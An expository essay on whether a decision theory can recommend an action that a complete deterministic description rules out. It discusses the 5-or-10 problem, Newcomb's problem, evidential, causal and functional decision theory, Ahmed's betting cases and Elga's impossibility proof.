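# Should a Decision Procedure Match the Mathematical Description of the Agent's Action?

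## A choice already settled by a complete description

Decision theory is the study of which action is rational for an agent that has several to choose from. This becomes puzzling when the agent is part of a deterministic universe, because a complete mathematical description of that universe already specifies which action the agent will take. Philosophers, logicians and computer scientists have all worked on how to reconcile the choice with the description.

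*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of their own environment, describes a universe that is a few lines of code long. The agent, itself a program, outputs 5 or 10, and the universe pays that many dollars. Suppose the agent simply tests each option. It substitutes 5 for its own output in the universe's code, runs the result and records a payoff of 5. It does the same with 10 and records a payoff of 10. Then it outputs the number with the higher payoff. No step is random, so anyone who has both programs can work through them by hand and find, before the agent runs, that it will output 10.

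The agent still has to do its trial runs. If "higher" were replaced with "lower" in its last step, it would take the 5, so its code determines the outcome through that comparison. Other procedures can do worse in the same universe. For example, Demski and Garrabrant's agent, which searches for proofs about its output, can end up with the 5.

### Determinism and complete descriptions

Determinism extends this situation from a page of code to the whole world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, a world is deterministic if its state at one time, together with laws of nature that hold everywhere and always, logically entails its state at all later times. Entailment here includes mathematical consequence, so the later states follow from the earlier one much as a sum follows from its terms.

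A complete description is a mathematical specification of the universe that fixes every event, including the agent's action. It may be an initial state plus laws, or a program whose run is the history of the universe. The state has to cover the whole universe. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman stays outdoors a little longer because a bright star has caught her eye. A month earlier the starlight was still outside the solar system, so even an exact description of the solar system at that date would not have fixed what she did. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Causal Determinism* mention a stricter variety, "strong determinism", in which the laws fix all events without a separate initial state. A program that takes no input is a fair model of that.

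Such a description can exist without anyone being able to use it. In 1820 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force and position at one instant and could calculate the whole future from them. According to later mathematical work cited in the encyclopedia's entry on determinism, no intelligence inside a universe remotely like ours would have the computing power to do this. There is also no agreement on whether our universe is deterministic, but the puzzle about choice only requires us to suppose that it is.

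People often move from determinism to fatalism, the view that certain things will happen no matter what anyone does. The ancient Lazy Argument does this by claiming that if it has been true from eternity that you will recover from an illness, you will recover whatever you do, so calling a doctor is pointless. *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the reply of the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, who accepted that fate settles the recovery but denied that it happens whatever you do. Some outcomes, such as a mortal's eventual death, do happen whatever one does. But a recovery that depends on treatment is "co-fated" with it, meaning that fate settles both and the recovery happens through the treatment. It can still be true that the patient would die without the doctor. The same is true of deliberation, since a person who accepts a job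 after thinking the offer over might not have accepted it without thinking.

Chrysippus's answer seems right as a defense of the usefulness of deliberating, and it also applies to the program, whose output of 10 depends on its trial runs. But it does not show that the agent had the power to do otherwise, and the Stoics themselves denied that people are free to choose between opposite actions. Their critic Carneades thought that our acts are in our power only if we have that freedom, and that an unbroken chain of natural causes would remove it.

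Yudkowsky's *Possibility and Could-ness* (2008) points out that an algorithm that searches for the best action has to suppose one output after another and work out what would follow from each, even though it will give only one of them. Yudkowsky adds that nobody can save computing time by writing a decision algorithm that directly outputs the only action it can output. Taken literally, this is too strong, because a programmer who knows the answer can write "return 10". But then the programmer has done the comparing, and the program will still return 10 in a universe where 5 is the better output.

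### Agent, procedure, theory and option

The agent is the whole thing that acts, such as a person or a program together with the machine that runs it. Its decision procedure is the process it runs to select an action, which in the small case consists of two trial runs and a comparison. A decision theory is a general rule that specifies which option is rational, whether or not any agent follows it. A procedure can select the action that is rational according to a theory without using the theory, by habit or by luck. A philosopher can also believe that a theory correctly identifies the rational act and still advise an engineer against building a machine that uses it, since others may treat the machine worse once they know how it decides.

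An option is an action that the procedure compares with others, and the options include actions that the complete description rules out. Taking the 5 is an option for the small program because the program tries it out, although the description contains only the 10. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, a paper on what decision theorists should count as options, explains that an agent can have an option it cannot take because "can" has several senses. In one sense, determinism does imply that we can do only what we actually do, but decision theory uses a different sense. Schwarz compares a person falling out of a helicopter with a hiker at a junction. The falling person will hit the ground whatever they believe or want. Which way the hiker turns depends on their beliefs and desires, and with suitably different ones they would decide differently. In this sense both turnings are available,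 even if physics has already settled which one the hiker takes.

Schwarz adds that the description of an option should not give away facts the agent is unsure of. For example, someone deciding whether to buy a lottery ticket that will lose is not weighing the option "buy a losing ticket". Most agents, most of the time, are also unsure which option they will take, so the description should not give that away either.

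### Newcomb's problem

Much of the debate concerns a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). In front of you are a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and you may take either the opaque box alone or both. A being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices has already predicted yours. If it predicted that you would take only the opaque box, it put $1,000,000 inside, and if it predicted that you would take both, it left the opaque box empty. You know all this.

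| | Being predicted one box | Being predicted both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| You take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whichever column is true. Yet nearly everyone who takes both gets $1,000, while nearly everyone who takes only one gets $1 million.

Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, a post on the forum LessWrong, turns the problem into a short deterministic program. The function agent() returns 1 for taking the opaque box and 2 for taking both, and the function world() returns the money. In slightly different notation from Slepnev's:

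```
def world():
    opaque  = 0 if agent() == 2 else 1000000
    visible = 1000 if agent() == 2 else 0
    return opaque + visible
```

The first line of the body predicts the agent's action by running the agent, and the second line is the action itself. Both lines call the same function, which returns the same number each time, so the prediction is always correct. If agent() returns 1, world() returns 1,000,000; if agent() returns 2, world() returns 1,000. The payoffs of $0 and $1,001,000 require a mistaken prediction, so they cannot occur. The program takes no input, so its code and the code of agent() together completely describe this universe. Slepnev also lets agent() read both pieces of code. The agent therefore has all the information about its situation, though it may not yet have worked out everything that follows from it.

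### The main decision theories

According to the standard theories, an agent should maximise expected utility. To calculate an option's expected utility, one multiplies the utility of each possible outcome (how much the agent values it) by its probability and adds up the products. The theories differ on which probability to use.

Evidential decision theory uses the probability of the outcome given that the agent takes the option, which is the ordinary conditional probability:

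EU(A) = Σ P(O | A) × U(O)

Here A is the option, and the sum runs over the outcomes O. The act counts as evidence about the world. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) work through Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, treating dollars as utility. Taking one box has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Taking both has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000, so the rational choice on evidential theory is to take one box.

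Causal decision theory counts only what the act would bring about. One version, which the philosopher Robert Stalnaker proposed in 1972, replaces the conditional probability with the probability of a conditional:

EU(A) = Σ P(A > O) × U(O)

The expression "A > O" means "if the agent were to do A, O would result". The predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, so taking only that box does not change its contents. Whatever probability p the agent gives to the million being there, p is therefore the same for both options. Taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, so on causal theory it is rational to take both. The most common objection is that people who take one box end up richer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, causal theorists reply that the problem is unusual and rewards irrationality.

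Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function and selects the output that would have the best results. A good predictor has in effect computed the same function, so the prediction varies with the output even though the physical act does not cause it. The expected values are again $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, so under this theory the agent should take one box. Updateless decision theory, a closely related theory that Wei Dai proposed in 2009, directs the agent to do whatever its earlier self would have committed it to doing, which also favours one box. Both theories remain contested. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an impasse between their supporters and academic critics, including Schwarz.

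### Implication, proof and soundness

When agents are programs, researchers often express the consequences of an option as a theorem, such as "if agent() returns 2, then world() returns 1,000". The "if" in these theorems is material implication, which is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Any implication with a false first part is therefore true, whatever its second part. For example, "if 7 is even, then 7 is greater than 100" is true because 7 is odd. Logicians call such a statement vacuously true. The program that takes the 10 does not output 5, so the statement "if the agent outputs 5, the universe pays a million dollars" is also vacuously true.

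Everyday conditionals about choices mean more than material implications do. A patient who called the doctor and recovered may believe "if I had not called, I would have died". Read as a material implication, that is true simply because the patient called, but so is "if I did not call, I will live for ever". On Stalnaker's account, such a conditional is true if its second part is true in the nearest possible world where its first part is true. This works well enough for the patient. But the output of a program whose code is given is a mathematical fact, and no possible world contains a different one. Stalnaker's account then counts every conditional about a different output as true, just as material implication does.

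A proof system consists of starting statements, called axioms, and rules for deriving further statements, both exact enough for a machine to check each step. In Newcomb's program, a short proof starts from the assumption that agent() returns 2. The first line of world() then sets the opaque box to 0, the second sets the visible money to 1,000, and the sum is 1,000. This proves "if agent() returns 2, then world() returns 1,000" without using the code of agent().

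A proof system is sound if it proves only true statements. A system whose axioms included "every odd number above 1 is prime" would be unsound, because it would prove that 9 is prime. A sound system can still prove vacuous truths, because they are true. A system that proves a contradiction has a worse problem, because it proves every statement. Suppose it proves both P and not-P. From P it can derive "P or Q" for any statement Q, and from "P or Q" and not-P it can derive Q.

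Suppose someone has worked through a program's code by hand and found the action it will take. Must a decision theory recommend that action, or can the rational option be one that the complete description rules out? Can the agent do the same calculation and finish before it acts, when its own deliberation is part of what it has to calculate? If it can, how does knowing which action it will take affect its comparison of the options?

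## What it means for a procedure and a description to agree

Whether an option can be rational when the complete description rules it out depends on what it means for the procedure and the description to match. The demand for a match can be read in three ways. A factual demand requires the output of the procedure the agent runs to equal the described action. A normative demand requires the action a decision theory recommends to equal the described action. A modelling demand requires the premises an agent uses while deliberating to be jointly consistent with the description. The factual demand is met by definition, and the normative demand fails whenever an agent chooses badly, so most of the real disagreement is about the modelling demand.

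### What the agent does and what it should do

A complete description of a universe specifies the output of the agent's procedure. If the 5-or-10 program outputs 10, a description in which it outputs 5 is false of that universe. Rewriting the program to take the lower payoff does not create a mismatch either, because the rewritten program belongs to a different universe, whose complete description contains the 5. If an agent reads what it believes to be a complete description of its universe and does something else out of spite, the description was wrong.

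The rewritten program is also a counterexample to the normative demand. It takes the 5, although the 10 is the right choice under any theory on which more money is better. This mismatch doesn't make the theory wrong, just as 7 × 8 is still 56 when a faulty calculator displays 54, even if a complete description of the calculator's circuits would explain the error.

If a theory had to recommend whatever action the description contains, no agent could act irrationally. The theory would also have to give different advice to people in the same situation with the same beliefs and desires. Suppose a universe contains two such people facing Newcomb's problem, and one takes only the opaque box while the other takes both. A theory that gives them the same advice must disagree with the description about one of them.

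### The argument from a single possible action

Many people still feel that there is something wrong with recommending an action that is certain not to happen. Suppose the description contains action a and a theory recommends action b. The argument that the theory must be wrong goes like this:

1. The description entails that the agent does a.
2. An agent cannot do what a complete description of its universe rules out, so it cannot do b.
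3. A theory should recommend only actions that the agent can take.
4. Therefore a theory that recommends b is wrong.

A second argument concludes that the recommendation is pointless even if it is correct:

1. Advice has a point only if it can change what happens.
2. Nothing can change what a complete description contains.
3. Therefore recommending b has no point, and neither does recommending a, which will happen anyway.

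The argument that the theory is wrong uses "can" in two senses. Determinism rules out b in the strict sense. But the principle that a theory should recommend only what an agent can do is plausible only in the looser sense, in which Schwarz's hiker can take either turning. If "can" is read strictly, the principle would excuse every error. For example, a doctor who gave the wrong drug could not have given the right one, so no medical theory should have recommended the right one.

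The argument that advice is pointless is a version of the Lazy Argument, and Chrysippus's reply works against it too. Advice can have a point without replacing any described event, because the description may include both the advice and an action the agent takes because of it. Advice has no effect on agents who would ignore it, but the reason is their stubbornness rather than determinism.

Pruss (2010), in *Causal decision theory and determinism*, gives an argument that does not depend on what the agent can do. Let K be everything causally upstream of the choice. To compare options A and B, the agent would like to know U(AK) and U(BK), the values of each option together with K. If determinism holds, K entails one of the options. Say it entails A. Then B together with K is a contradiction, so U(BK) is undefined. Pruss imagines someone called Fred who knows K and therefore knows what the agent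 will choose. It makes no sense for Fred to ask which choice would be better news. The agent knows less than Fred, but an agent who is sure of determinism knows that one of the two values they are trying to estimate does not exist. Pruss concludes that such an agent cannot consistently deliberate.

This does seem to rule out evaluating each option by adding it to all the upstream facts. But the 5-or-10 program gets a well-defined payoff from each of its trial runs, and it could do so while certain that its universe is deterministic. The trial runs leave out one upstream fact, the output of the program's own code. Pruss's argument therefore raises the question of which facts an agent may leave out, which is the subject of the modelling demand.

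### Three kinds of agent

The argument from a single possible action also looks different depending on how the agent is related to the theory.

Suppose first that the agent implements the theory, so its procedure works out and outputs what the theory recommends. If the theory recommends b, the agent does b, and the description contains b. The argument's starting case, in which the theory recommends b but the description contains a, cannot arise. The theory and description match for this agent, but only because finding the described action requires working out the recommendation.

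An agent that does not implement the theory may take one action when the theory recommends another. The theory can still be useful to people such as a programmer who wants to repair the agent or a buyer who wants to know how much its mistakes will cost.

The hardest case is an agent that is still choosing which theory to adopt. The description already fixes which one it will adopt, but the agent gets there by comparing theories, so the comparison matters just as the program's trial runs do. However, a good reason to adopt a theory may not be a good reason to do what it recommends. *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, a post on LessWrong, illustrates this with blackmail. People who would never pay tend not to receive threats, and nearly everyone agrees that this is a reason to become such a person in advance. It is not clearly a reason to refuse if you have never thought about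 the matter and have already been threatened. Schwarz makes the related point that in Newcomb's problem, binding yourself before the prediction to take one box turns your future self into an automaton that carries out a plan and no longer decides anything.

### Whether a choice remains at the moment of acting

Two participants in a LessWrong discussion of Newcomb's problem disagreed about this. In their version, the predictor examines the agent at time 1 and the agent acts at time 4. One participant held that a deterministic agent is committed by time 1, whether it knows this or not. By time 4 it has only one option left, so it hardly matters which decision theory anyone applies then. The participant compared this to applying decision theory to billiard balls that would prefer to stay on the table. The participant would instead place the choice before time 1, when even causal decision theory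 recommends becoming a one-boxer, because what the agent becomes will affect the prediction.

The other participant replied that the agent still has to run its algorithm at time 4. Physics may have settled the output, but the agent does not have the output until it computes it. We therefore want an algorithm that returns "one box" at time 4, and causal decision theory does not.

The reply is correct that the computation at time 4 matters, because an agent with a different algorithm would act differently then. Moving the choice to before time 1 also replaces the original question with the easier question of what to become.

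But the first participant's other suggestion is harder to dismiss. If the model contains only two cases, one box with the million or both boxes with the thousand, then causal decision theory recommends taking one box. On this view, it recommends both only because people apply it to a model that includes mistaken predictions, which a perfect predictor never makes. The opponent answered that causal decision theory evaluates an act after cutting its connections to earlier causes, so the prediction must stay the same whichever act the agent considers, and that a theory without this rule is no longer causal decision theory. Each was right about what follows from their own model, but they disagreed about whether an agent may reason about combinations of act and prediction that cannot occur.

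### How consistent the premises must be

The weakest version of the modelling demand requires only that the agent's beliefs, before it supposes that it takes any particular option, not contradict the description. This is reasonable, since false beliefs about the boxes lead to bad choices. The strictest version requires consistency with the description even after the agent supposes that it takes an option. The agent may then suppose only the action it will actually take, so it has nothing to compare that action with. An intermediate version requires each supposition to describe a universe that is possible in itself, even though only one of these universes is actual.

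*Decisions*, a LessWrong post on choice and determinism, supports the intermediate version. If each state of the brain allows only one choice, a different choice requires a different brain state, and so a different present and past. People usually assume instead that nothing settles their choice before they make it, and that the past and present are the same whichever way they choose. In everyday decisions, we can imagine a different choice with the same brain state because nothing we care about depends on the inconsistency. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has examined the brain, so the inconsistency affects how much money the person gets.

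The post therefore recommends imagining a complete universe for each option, including everything that would have to be different in the past as well as the future. The agent then ranks these universes as if it were choosing among them from outside. If the predictor is perfect, one universe contains a one-boxer with $1 million and the other a two-boxer with $1,000, so the agent should take one box. Choosing from outside does not recreate Newcomb's problem, because the predictor in each universe predicts only the agent inside it.

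The post leaves open how to construct these universes in general. It also acknowledges that the comparison may be unfair, since an agent with a full box and an agent with an empty one seem to face different problems. Causal theorists would make the same complaint. They argue for taking both boxes by comparing the two acts with the contents held fixed, which requires the payoffs of $0 and $1,001,000. Requiring each supposition to be consistent removes those payoffs, so the intermediate demand already favours one-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

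Causal theorists also have a consistency problem, which the philosopher Arif Ahmed has used against them in betting cases. An agent controls neither the distant past nor the laws of nature, so it seems right to hold both fixed for every option. Under determinism, however, the past and the laws together entail a single act. In *Decision-making under determinism*, Schwarz considers holding both fixed anyway and asking what would follow if one event replaced another. Suppose the past and the laws entail that you lower your arm, and you ask what would happen if you raised it. If everything else stays the same, you both raise your arm and lower it. Schwarz doubts that we can assign a value to such an outcome.

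A comment under the LessWrong post *Counterfactuals are confusing because of an ontological shift* suggests that the agent should use partial models, which specify only some facts about the world. The agent fills in more details as it deliberates. When it fills in its own decision, it does so everywhere at once, both for itself and in every prediction of that decision. A model that leaves the decision blank need not contradict the description. But to compare two options, the agent has to fill in the blank in two ways, and one of the completed models will contradict the description. Partial models therefore satisfy the weakest version of the demand but not the strictest.

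What the agent supposes also matters. Yudkowsky and Soares have the agent suppose that its decision function has a certain output, which is mathematically false for every output but one. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz asks why the agent should not instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A". Agents of that kind are possible, so this supposition does not contradict mathematics, but if the agent will not choose A, the supposition still contradicts the complete description.

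### Deciding as learning which world one lives in

Another response is to give up the idea that the agent selects among outcomes. According to *Decisions are not about changing the world*, a LessWrong post from 2018, making a decision is the experience of finding out which possible world is actual. The post compares us to passengers who watch the landscape go by and believe they are steering. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the only possible worlds are one with a rich one-boxer and one with a poor two-boxer. If you decide to take one box, you learn that you live in the first.

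The post applies the same method to a game between two people who know that they reason alike. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000, and if both defect, each receives $1,000. A player who defects alone receives $1,001,000 and leaves the other with nothing. Because they reason alike, they will make the same choice, which rules out the worlds where only one defects. Of the two worlds that remain, the one where both cooperate is better.

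This view is partly right, because an agent that has not finished deliberating does not know which world it lives in. But what we learn about is usually there whether we learn it or not. A thermometer shows a temperature that the room would have had anyway, while the 5-or-10 program would not have received 10 if its comparison had come out the other way. The image of the passenger leaves out this dependence. One commenter on the post objected that real drivers use steering wheels to steer their cars.

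Another commenter asked how an agent should list the possible worlds. In the post's examples, the story supplies the list. But if an agent knows its own source code, "I take one box" and "I take both boxes" are claims about what that code outputs, and one of them is logically impossible. The commenter considered finding a general procedure for listing such worlds an open problem. For the 5-or-10 program, the list contains worlds with outputs 5 and 10, but none with output 7, because the program compares 5 and 10. We therefore need to know the options before we can make the list. Mullen (2018), in a doctoral thesis on options, argues that the agent's own perspective determines them. If that is right, the list of worlds comes from the agent's deliberation and cannot replace it.

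The same commenter described a game in which two such agents might never finish reasoning. Each player chooses 0 or 1. If player 1 chooses x and player 2 chooses y, player 1 receives 9y − x and player 2 receives 10x − y.

| Player 1 chooses | Player 2 chooses | Player 1 receives | Player 2 receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 9 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 9 |

A player who chooses 1 loses one point, and the other player gains much more. Player 1 would gladly choose 1 if player 2 would then choose 1 too. To find out, player 1 has to simulate player 2, who is simulating player 1, and neither simulation ends. The post's author replied that one can list the four worlds without simulating anyone, and that we need to know more about the players before we can say how probable each world is. That is true, but the list does not settle what either player should choose.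 The author then explained that the post was not proposing a decision theory, since making decisions would require a freedom that nobody has.

### Choosing which facts to ignore

If an agent reasons from every fact it knows, including that it always takes the best action, it can derive a contradiction when it supposes that it takes a worse one. It therefore has to ignore some of what it knows, and the problem is to specify which facts. In a comment on Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), Gary Drescher, who wrote about choice in a mechanical universe in *Good and Real*, suggested that the agent could choose its own premises.

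In what Drescher called metacircular decision theory, the agent also chooses which facts to ignore. For each set of facts it might ignore, it works out which action it would select if it evaluated its options without those facts, and how well things would then go. It adopts the set with the best result and repeats the process until its choice of what to ignore no longer changes its action.

In Newcomb's problem, for example, the agent might ignore the predictor's accuracy and remember that the boxes' contents are already settled, in which case it will take both boxes. If it instead remembers the accuracy and ignores that the contents are settled, it will take one. Under metacircular theory, the agent should adopt whichever way of reasoning leads to the better result, but it needs a way to work out what the results would be.

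Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009) raises the objection that the process has to start from some decision theory, and that different starting points may lead to different stable results, or to a cycle that never settles. Yudkowsky's example is an agent that starts with causal decision theory and applies the metacircular test at 7 a.m. It calculates that a change in its reasoning can affect predictors that examine it after 7 but not those that examined it earlier. So it adopts timeless decision theory, a forerunner of functional decision theory that also recommends one box, for the later predictors only, and keeps causal decision theory for the earlier ones. When it applies the test again, it finds nothing to change.

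This agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000 if the predictor examined it at 6 a.m., but takes one box and gets $1 million if the predictor examined it at 8 a.m. An agent that had started with timeless theory would take one box in both cases, and it would also have no reason to change by its own standard. Yudkowsky therefore regarded metacircular consistency as a test for theories, not yet as a complete theory. Drescher replied that the proposal had been "hastily specified" and was too simple to be correct, but he still hoped for a higher criterion that would tell us which way of evaluating actions is right, and why.

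### Scoring theories by imposing them on a population

We might avoid depending on a starting theory by judging theories from outside the agent. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) takes the viewpoint of a policymaker who could, through education or regulation, get a whole population to use a particular decision theory. It scores a theory d by E(U(d)), the average utility people would have if everyone used d.

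Sjölander calculates the score with structural equations, in which each variable is a function of its causes and a term for everything else that affects it. An agent is one complete setting of these terms. The setting fixes which theory the agent uses, what it does and what it receives, so it serves as a complete description within the model. To impose a theory, we delete the equation that determines which theory the agent uses, put d in its place and recalculate everything that depends on it. Since the score depends on what would happen if people used the theory, a theory can score well even if nobody uses it.

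The paper also introduces personal decision theory, under which each agent maximises its own expected utility instead of the average for the population. Suppose smoking suits 60% of people and not smoking suits the rest, and everyone has a utility of 1 if they do what suits them and 0 otherwise. In Sjölander's model, causal decision theory relies on population averages, so if everyone used it, everyone would smoke and the score would be 0.6. If everyone used personal decision theory and knew what suited them, the score would be 1. Sjölander proves that personal theory scores at least as well as any other, and causal theory at least as well as evidential theory. Both results assume that agents have correct models of the quantities their theory uses and that the theory affects their utility only through their acts.

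Newcomb's problem can violate the second assumption, because the predictor may respond to the theory itself. Let x be the small sum and z the large one. The score is then

E(U(d)) = x × P(agent takes both) + z × (1 − P(predictor expects both))

with both probabilities calculated as if everyone used d. Users of causal theory take both boxes. Users of evidential theory take one, provided the predictor is accurate enough. Let Δ be the amount by which the probability of a two-box prediction would rise if we imposed causal theory instead of evidential theory. Causal theory has the higher score if Δ is less than x/z, which is 0.001 for the usual sums.

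If the predictor relies only on people's age and sex, imposing a theory does not change the predictions, so Δ is 0 and causal theory scores $1,000 more. But if the predictor can observe eye movements or brain activity that reveal which theory a person uses, Δ may be close to 1. If Δ is 0.98, evidential theory scores $979,000 more.

This clearly answers the policymaker's question, but a person already standing in front of the boxes faces a different question. A causal theorist could agree that schools should teach one-boxing and still maintain that this person should take both boxes. The score also doesn't fully escape Yudkowsky's objection, because it measures the effects of imposing a theory, which is a causal standard. Someone who starts from an evidential standard could compare the people who already use each theory. Suppose that older people tend to use evidential theory, and that the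 predictor predicts from age alone that older people will take one box. Users of evidential theory will then find the million more often, so their theory may rank higher on this standard, even though imposing it on everyone would not fill any more boxes.

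## Choosing when the past and the laws settle the act

In a deterministic universe, the past and the laws together entail a single act, so a causal theorist cannot hold both fixed for every option. An agent who supposes a different act must also suppose a different past, suppose different laws or accept a contradiction. Ahmed, who defends evidential decision theory, devised two bets whose payoffs depend on the past or the laws, so it matters which of these three the agent does.

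### Ahmed's two bets

Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* describes a version of Betting on the Past in which you are certain that determinism is true. You take Bet 1 by raising your arm and Bet 2 by not raising it. Both are bets on P, the proposition that the state of the universe at noon yesterday, together with the actual laws, determines that you take Bet 2.

| | P is true | P is false |
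|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | You win $10 | You lose $1 |
| Bet 2 | You win $1 | You lose $10 |

Nothing you do now can affect yesterday or the laws, so causal theory uses the same credence in P (the same degree of belief) for both bets. If that credence is p, the calculation is:

EU(Bet 1) = 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1

EU(Bet 2) = p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

Bet 1 pays $9 more in each column, so it is better by $9 whatever p is. This is the same argument as the one for two-boxing.

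But you know that if you take Bet 1, the past determined that you would, so P is false and you lose $1. If you take Bet 2, P is true and you win $1. The $10 win and the $10 loss cannot happen. So causal theory recommends a bet that is sure to lose over one that is sure to win. Evidential theory uses the probability of P given each bet, which is 0 for Bet 1 and 1 for Bet 2, so it recommends Bet 2. Kment compares taking Bet 1 to betting that you are not taking that very bet.

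Ahmed's other case is Betting on the Laws. In the version given in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (Williamson and Sandgren 2021), a scientist is almost certain that a deterministic system of laws, L, governs the universe. The scientist has to end a paper by endorsing or denying L and cares only about writing the truth, so the scientist should obviously endorse L.

Standard causal theory permits the denial because of how philosophers usually work out what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Stalnaker's account uses the nearest possible world where the person does so, and in 1979 David Lewis proposed a measure of nearness. On his view, the nearest world matches ours until shortly before the act, when a small "miracle", an event that breaks our laws, causes the different act. If L is true in our world, it is therefore false in that one. The possible cases are then as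 follows.

| What is actually so | Endorsing L would be | Denying L would be |
|---|---|---|
| L is true and the scientist endorses it | Correct | Correct |
| L is true and the scientist denies it | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| L is false and the scientist endorses it | Incorrect | Correct or incorrect |
| L is false and the scientist denies it | Correct or incorrect | Correct |

In every row where endorsing L would be correct, denying it would be correct too. Denying L therefore has at least as high an expected utility as endorsing it, even for a scientist who is 99% sure of L.

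One way to avoid this is to let the past vary instead. Cian Dorr and others argue that the nearest world obeys our laws perfectly but has a slightly different past, perhaps only in microscopic detail. Causal theory then recommends endorsing L. It also recommends Bet 2 in Betting on the Past, because if you had raised your arm, yesterday would have been different and P would have been false.

However, the same trouble arises for bets on history. Williamson and Sandgren imagine a scientist who is certain of determinism and has excellent evidence that the universe was once in a particular state. If the past varies with the act, causal theory permits this scientist to deny that the universe was ever in that state. Kment similarly rewrites P so that it refers to yesterday's actual state and to whatever the laws are. A different past then makes no difference to P, and Bet 1 again comes out ahead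 by 9 under causal theory.

### Elga's proof

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that no way of supposing an act avoids all these failures, at least for theories that use a single kind of supposition. In such theories, the agent starts from its credences, supposes that it takes an option, and averages the values of the outcomes using the resulting probabilities. Evidential theory and the main versions of causal theory all work this way and differ only in how they get from the original credences to the new probabilities.

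Elga uses two problems with the same agent, the same credences and the same two acts. The agent thinks L is more likely true than false. H is the proposition that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, together with L, entails that the agent raises its hand now.

In the laws problem, raising the hand endorses L and keeping it down denies L. A true answer is worth 1 and a false one 0. In the matched Newcomb problem, the agent instead values the truth of H at M and keeping the hand down at a smaller amount, T. The truth of H corresponds to the million in the opaque box, since it was settled long ago. Raising the hand corresponds to taking one box. Keeping it down corresponds to taking both, because it adds T whether H is true or false.

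The agent's probabilities after supposing each act are:

| | H and L | H, not L | L, not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing the hand goes up | a | b | 0 | c |
| Supposing the hand stays down | 0 | d | e | f |

The zeros are there because H and L together entail that the hand goes up, while L without H entails that it stays down.

Suppose a theory recommends endorsing L. The probability that the endorsement is true is a, and the probability that the denial is true is d + f, so

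d + f < a.

Suppose the theory also recommends keeping the hand down in the Newcomb problem. Then M(a + b) must be less than Md + T, which means that a + b − d is less than T/M. Two-boxers say that this holds for any positive M and T, however small the extra sum is compared with the large one. So a + b − d cannot be above 0, and

a ≤ d − b.

Together, the two conditions imply d + f < d − b, so b + f would have to be negative. Probabilities can't be negative, so no theory of this kind can give both recommendations.

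The proof assumes that both problems are genuine decisions, that impossible combinations get probability 0, and that the agent uses the same credences and the same method of supposing acts in both. It does not assume that the agent is certain of determinism.

The conflict arises, for example, for a theory that holds the past fixed. On such a theory, H is equally likely under both suppositions, so a + b = d. Then d + f is at least as large as a, and the theory permits the agent to deny L.

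Elga also considers holding both the past and the laws fixed, adapting an argument from the philosopher Toby Solomon. If H is equally likely under both suppositions, a + b = d. If L is also equally likely under both, a = e. The second row of the table must sum to 1, so (a + b) + a + f = 1, and a is at most one half. But a is now the agent's credence in L, which was assumed to be above one half. So an agent who thinks L is probably true cannot keep its credences in both H and L unchanged while it compares the acts.

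Elga, a causal theorist, finds both recommendations and the single kind of supposition attractive, and does not choose which to give up.

### Is there a decision at all?

Some causal theorists reply that these are not real decisions. Jordan Howard Sobel argued in 1988 that someone who is sure that only one of two acts is possible cannot consistently regard both as open. Sobel was discussing infallible predictors, but his argument applies equally to determinism. If it works, though, someone convinced of determinism never makes a real decision.

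James Joyce's version is more limited. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella can describe the possible states of the world as "rain" and "no rain", which leave both acts open. Betting on the Past allows no such description, because the payoffs depend on what the past determines. If you are confident but not certain that determinism is true, Joyce advises evaluating the bets assuming that determinism is false, since otherwise you have no choice to make.

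Kment objects with a bet on determinism. One option pays $1 million if determinism is true and nothing if it is false. The other loses $1 million if determinism is true and pays $1 if it is false. If you are very confident that determinism is true but consider only the case where it is false, you will choose the second option, risking $1 million to win $1, which is surely a mistake.

In *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (2020), Sandgren and Williamson describe a case where the past rules out only one of three acts, so a choice remains whatever the past was like.

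| | State 1 (rules out A) | State 2 (rules out B) | State 3 (rules out C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Act B | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Act C | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Ordinary causal theory recommends A if you are confident enough of State 1, where A would pay 100. But State 1 rules A out, so nobody who does A can get the 100. B and C are each certain to pay 10. Joyce's reply doesn't help, since even Joyce should agree that this is a decision. We need a way to treat the case as a decision while disregarding the impossible payoffs.

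### Disregarding impossible outcomes

Sandgren and Williamson's selective causal decision theory has three steps. The agent first identifies the combinations of act and state that it should not take seriously, such as those it knows would break the actual laws. Then, for each option, it sets aside the states that form such a combination with that option and rescales its credences in the other states to add up to 1. Finally, it calculates causal expected utility with the rescaled credences.

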